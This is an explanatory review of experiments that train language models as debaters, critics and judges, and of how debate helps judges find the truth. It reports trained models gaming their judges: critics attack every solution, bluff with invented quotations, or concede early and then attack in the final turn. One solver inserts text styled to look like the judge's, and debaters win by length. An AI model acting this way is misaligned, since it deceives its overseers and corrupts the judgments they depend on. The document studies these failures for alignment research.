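Training taught the model a habit that resembles concession. In early runs, it learned to open its arguments for wrong answers by granting that the right answer might seem correct at first glance, then saying that a closer look supported its own. The judge favoured this opening. A script that searched for concessions might count it as one, although the debater was still defending its answer. The habit stopped being a problem once the researchers trained the judge on the correct answers at the same time, presumably because the judge learned to discount it.

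Khan and colleagues tried imitation instead. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5, training it further on a small set of arguments from the human debates that Michael and colleagues had collected. Its persuasiveness rating rose but stayed below that of Claude 2.0. GPT-3.5 could read only short texts, so they had to cut the training stories and test it on magazine articles. They concluded that the model could not produce compelling debates or follow complicated prompts. Putting examples of past debates in Claude 2.1's prompt was no more successful, since eight examples raised its rating slightly and 32 lowered it. These ratings don't show whether either model conceded less or defended wrong answers better.

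In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) first trained a small Llama model to imitate 2,574 speeches by people and GPT-4-Turbo. The model then learned through self-play, debating copies of itself on 1,252 questions about stories and defending both answers to each one.

At each turn, the model in training wrote two speeches for the same side. The researchers played out the debate from each speech and noted how confident the judge ended up in that side. Training then favoured the speech that left the judge more confident. Suppose Bob is defending the answer 38.4, and the judge finishes 20% confident in it after one speech and 5% after the other. Bob loses both debates, but training still favours the first speech. An outright concession would usually leave the judge with very little confidence, so this method should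 make concessions rarer.

After self-play, the model beat the version trained only by imitation 82.5% of the time. In each contest, the two debated a question twice, swapping sides, and the winner needed an average judge confidence above 50% across both debates. A model that conceded whenever it had the wrong answer could win only if the judge was almost certain of its answer in the other debate. The high win rate therefore suggests that the model didn't concede often. But it combines results from both sides, so it doesn't show how much the model improved at defending wrong answers.

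A breakdown by question difficulty gives some indirect evidence about how well models defend answers they would not have chosen. When Arnesen and colleagues let the imitation-trained model pick which answer to defend, it picked the right one 66% of the time. On the other 34% of questions, the judge still sided with the right answer in 65.7% of debates, averaged over different stages of training, and did so more often as the debaters became more skilled. The debater with the right answer on these questions was defending a side the model had not picked, so training seems to have improved its advocacy for some of these answers, relative to an equally trained opponent. However, the side a model picks is only a rough sign of what it believes.

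After training, the model's speeches contained 96% more quoted words, which gave the judge better evidence from both sides, and the judge's accuracy rose by four percentage points. But training didn't clearly teach the debaters to answer each other, and there was little sign that their replies mattered. The judge was right 77% of the time after debates and 75% of the time after reading two consultants who argued for opposite answers without seeing each other's speeches. Debates with one turn were as useful as debates with two. In one published transcript, both debaters begin their second speech by accusing the other of misinterpreting a character's words. Arnesen and colleagues could not tell whether the debaters failed to find real flaws or the judge ignored the flaws they found.

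Llama-8B refused when Wang and colleagues asked it to argue for abandoning marriage, and they used imitation to overcome refusals like this. GPT-4o wrote example arguments on 100 topics, setting out its reasoning before each one, and the researchers trained Llama-8B to imitate them. The model then debated another 510 topics, and they trained it further to favour the responses that scored higher on an automatic measure of argument quality. The finished system could also search the web. Human raters scored Llama-8B at 0.38 out of 1 before these changes and 0.74 after them.

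Imitation alone raised the automatic score from 0.39 to 0.60. A refusal presumably scores badly, so the average could have risen because the model refused less, argued better or both. Counting refusals before and after training would separate these effects. The topics were matters of opinion, so the result is weak evidence of whether imitation would help a model defend a wrong answer in arithmetic.

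### A critic that learned to attack everything

In a different format, only one model, the proposer, has an answer to defend. It solves a problem, a critic comments on the solution, and a judge decides whether the solution is correct. Training rewards the proposer when the judge accepts the solution and the critic when the judge rejects it.

Researchers who trained models this way in 2026 chose the format because two debaters who each proposed a solution often proposed essentially the same one. The debaters then agreed with each other or argued about superficial details. A critic that earns its reward only from rejections has a reason to disagree even when it would have given the same answer.

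The researchers used competition maths problems, with copies of one Qwen model as proposer and critic and a smaller Llama model as judge. The critic learned to condemn every solution as incomplete or inadequate as a proof, whether or not it contained an error. The judge became much less accurate after the first 50 steps of training, mainly because it rejected more correct solutions. The same thing happened more slowly when the judge was another copy of the Qwen model.

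In a version with four turns, the critic learned to agree first and attack later. It opened by saying that the solution appeared correct, which gave the proposer nothing to rebut. In the last turn, when the proposer could no longer reply, the critic declared the solution incorrect. A script that counted concessions would have counted the opening comment as one, so anyone who counts concessions by trained debaters should check whether each one lasts until the end of the debate.

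The researchers thought this happened because the critic gained nothing from honesty and had the last word. They suggested having both models write their final statements at the same time, or penalising the critic when the proposer exposes a baseless attack, but had not yet tested either.

The proposer's answers still became more accurate, as they did in runs without a critic. With the weaker judge, the proposer ended up more accurate when it faced a critic than when it argued alone. Even a proposer that expects rejection is most likely to be accepted if its solution is correct, so a dishonest critic does not necessarily ruin the proposer's training. But these results came from a single run of each format, and Kenton and colleagues point out that the model could already solve most of the problems before training.

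### What an attack tells the judge

Suppose 75 of every 100 solutions are correct. If the critic attacks all 100, or approves all 100, the judge learns nothing from its verdict on any one solution, because that solution is still 75% likely to be correct.

A critic that attacks 20 of the 25 wrong solutions and only 15 of the 75 correct ones is far more useful. An attacked solution is now 57% likely to be wrong, and one that the critic leaves alone is 92% likely to be correct. In general, an attack changes the odds that a solution is wrong as follows:

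odds after attack = odds before × P(attack | wrong) / P(attack | correct)

The two probabilities are how often the critic attacks wrong and correct solutions. If the critic always attacks, both equal 1 and the odds stay the same. If it never attacks, its approval is equally uninformative.

In assigned-side debate, Alice and Bob also attack each other every time, as the experimenter tells them to, so the judge has to learn from what they say. The judge can check Alice's sum, and Bob can't make a true objection of that kind against 40, so a judge who checks can tell their attacks apart. If a critic calls every solution incomplete, the judge can't do this, because the critic makes the same objection to correct and wrong solutions. Constant attack is therefore harmless if the attacks name specific errors and the judge can tell real errors from invented ones.

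### Two critic prompts with one outcome

Kenton and colleagues used harder problems, similar to those in a selective American school competition. One Gemini model learned to both solve the problems and criticise solutions, and a smaller Gemini model judged. They tried two prompts for the critic:

- One told the critic to put the truth first. It had to explain the decisive error if the solution was wrong, and confirm the solution if it was correct.
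- The other asked for the strongest evidence against the solution. If the critic found no error, it was not to suggest that the solution was correct, but to point out the part that most needed checking.

Training rewarded the critic for rejections under both prompts. Early in training the critic often conceded, but by the end it rarely did, and under both prompts it learned to attack and nitpick. This is the most direct evidence that training can remove concessions, although it comes from a reading of transcripts rather than a published count. Under the truth-first prompt, some of the concessions that training removed were presumably honest confirmations of correct solutions.

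Some of the late attacks were useful. The critic pointed out steps the solver had skipped or claims it had not justified, and the judge found these objections convincing. The critic also quibbled over wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers, but this rarely won a majority of the eight votes that Kenton and colleagues took from the judge.

Weakening the judge by stopping it from reasoning before its verdict and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words made the critic behave worse. The critic mostly bluffed, inventing quotations or falsely claiming that the solver had misread the problem, and the judge was easily swayed. A judge that could check the mathematics therefore gave the critic more reason to find real errors. Letting the solver reply also made the judge's verdicts more reliable, even though the solver used the turn to accuse the critic in capital letters.

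The critic could also win without a good argument by writing at length. In preliminary runs without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer comments and soon won almost every debate, because the judge favoured long comments. Kenton and colleagues then set limits of 50, 100 or 150 words in different runs and penalised the critic for exceeding them. All three limits kept the contest balanced enough for the solver to keep learning, although at 150 words the critic became more aggressive and occasionally dominated. A drawback of the limits is that a critic may need more than 150 words to explain a subtle error.

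At its best point in training, the solver got 74.7% of new problems right with a critic and 72.6% without one. Training on the correct answers, which isn't possible when nobody knows them, gave 77.3%. The result with a critic combines four runs, covering the three word limits and the prompt to attack, so it doesn't show which prompt was better. Accuracy stayed near its peak with a critic but fell later in training without one, as the solver learned to fool the judge, for instance by inserting comments made to look like the judge's.

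These figures measure the solver's answers, not the quality of the opposition. A separate test, in which Kenton and colleagues trained the critic only to say whether a solution was correct, suggests that it could have been more informative, since it learned to do this reasonably well. In the main experiment, it had no incentive to tell the judge when it judged a solution correct, so its failure to confirm correct solutions reflects the contest's incentives more than a lack of ability. Rewarding the critic for convincing the judge of the truth worked only slowly, perhaps because the judge's verdicts were erratic or hard to change.

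### Debaters without honesty training

None of these training experiments compared a helpful-only model with an ordinary one, so they don't test Khan and colleagues' suggestion that helpful-only models would debate better.

Fleming, in *Replicating Increased Truthfulness with AI Debate*, planned to repeat the story debates with a base model, which is trained only to predict text. Technical problems and lack of time prevented this, so Fleming used GPT-4 Turbo instead. A base model would also have been a poor test of the idea, because it lacks training in following instructions as well as in honesty. It might fail to argue for its side because it doesn't follow the rules of the debate.

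Removing honesty training may no longer be necessary, since GPT-5 never conceded when Jones and colleagues gave it permission to lie. Removing it might also make other problems worse. A helpful-only Bob might defend 38.4 without hesitation, but he might also be more willing to invent a rule of arithmetic, and he would still have no good reply to Alice's check.

A fair test would need two versions of one model that differ only in honesty training. Each version would argue both answers to the same questions against the same opponent, and the experimenter could count concessions and invented claims separately. If the version without honesty training argued better for true answers that it thinks are false, removing honesty training would help the judge find the truth on questions where the model is mistaken.

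### Training models to resist and accept persuasion

In free-answer debate, a model has to keep its answer when it is right and give it up when it is wrong. Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, trained models to do both.

They had two small models discuss trivia questions, with prompts that told them to persuade in different ways and to be either receptive or resistant. At each turn, a model wrote several alternative replies, so that each conversation branched like a tree. Every reply then received a score:

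score = 1 if the reply's answer is right, otherwise 0, plus the scores of all replies directly below it

For example, "I disagree" contains no answer, so it scores nothing by itself, but it scores 2 if the branches below it contain two right answers. Training taught the models to prefer the higher-scoring of two replies to the same message. Some comparisons rewarded resisting a wrong answer, and others rewarded accepting a right one. Those that rewarded resistance were more common, so the researchers discarded some of them to balance the two kinds. They also trained models on only one kind to see how the results differed.

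The researchers tested the models in two ways. In one test, an adversary argued repeatedly for false claims. In the other, they answered every reply with "I don't think so. Are you sure?" and then asked for a final answer. The table gives percentages for Llama-3.1-70B, averaged over three training runs.

| Extra training | Adopted the false claim | Right before challenge | Right after challenge |
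|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8 | 73.1 | 40.1 |
| Accepting only | 85.8 | 65.2 | 55.7 |
| Resisting only | 15.1 | 43.9 | 43.5 |
| Both | 22.7 | 73.2 | 73.4 |

Training only to resist gave the best protection against false claims, but it made the model much less accurate even before anyone challenged it. The size of this drop varied widely between runs. Looking only at the change in accuracy after the challenge would hide the drop and make the model look firm. The model trained on both kinds of example kept its accuracy and was almost as hard to mislead. It scored nearly the same before and after the challenge, but it may still have changed some answers, because changes in opposite directions would cancel out.

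Neither test rewards a model for accepting a correction. The researchers therefore built a third test, in which the other speaker was right in half the cases and wrong in the rest. Average accuracy across three models rose from 48.9% to 63.9% after balanced training, which used both kinds of example. Training on only one kind made models worse at the other. The prompts Hussain and Nielbo tested had mostly improved either resistance or openness while worsening the other, whereas balanced training improved both.

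The trained models mainly compared how plausible the two answers were. They switched when they gave the other speaker's answer a high probability and their own a low one, and the speaker's apparent confidence mattered less. This should make empty assertions less persuasive. But the comparison depends on the model's existing knowledge, so a model with a misconception may reject a correct peer for the same reason that it rejects a wrong one.

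Stengel-Eskin and colleagues also paired Llama-3.1-70B with the smaller Llama-3.1-8B in debates about 1,000 trivia questions. Both models first answered separately. The researchers had found that, without this step, the second model generally adopted the first one's answer, even if it would have given a different answer alone. Before balanced training, the pair's accuracy after discussion was 8.7 points lower when the model with the wrong answer spoke first. Training largely removed this effect and raised average accuracy from 71.7% to 74.2%.

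The larger model got about 73% right alone on a similar set of trivia questions. Discussion with a weaker partner therefore seems to have lowered its accuracy slightly before training and raised it by about one point afterwards. Balanced training mainly prevented the weaker model from lowering the stronger one's accuracy. The comparison has no control without a partner, so some of the remaining gain could come from having another chance to answer.

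Balanced training would be a mistake for assigned-side debate because it rewards right answers, so Bob would learn to abandon 38.4 as soon as Alice gave him a good reason. Self-play, as used by Arnesen and colleagues, has the opposite drawback in free-answer debate, because it teaches a model to defend whatever answer it has without teaching it to recognise when that answer is wrong.
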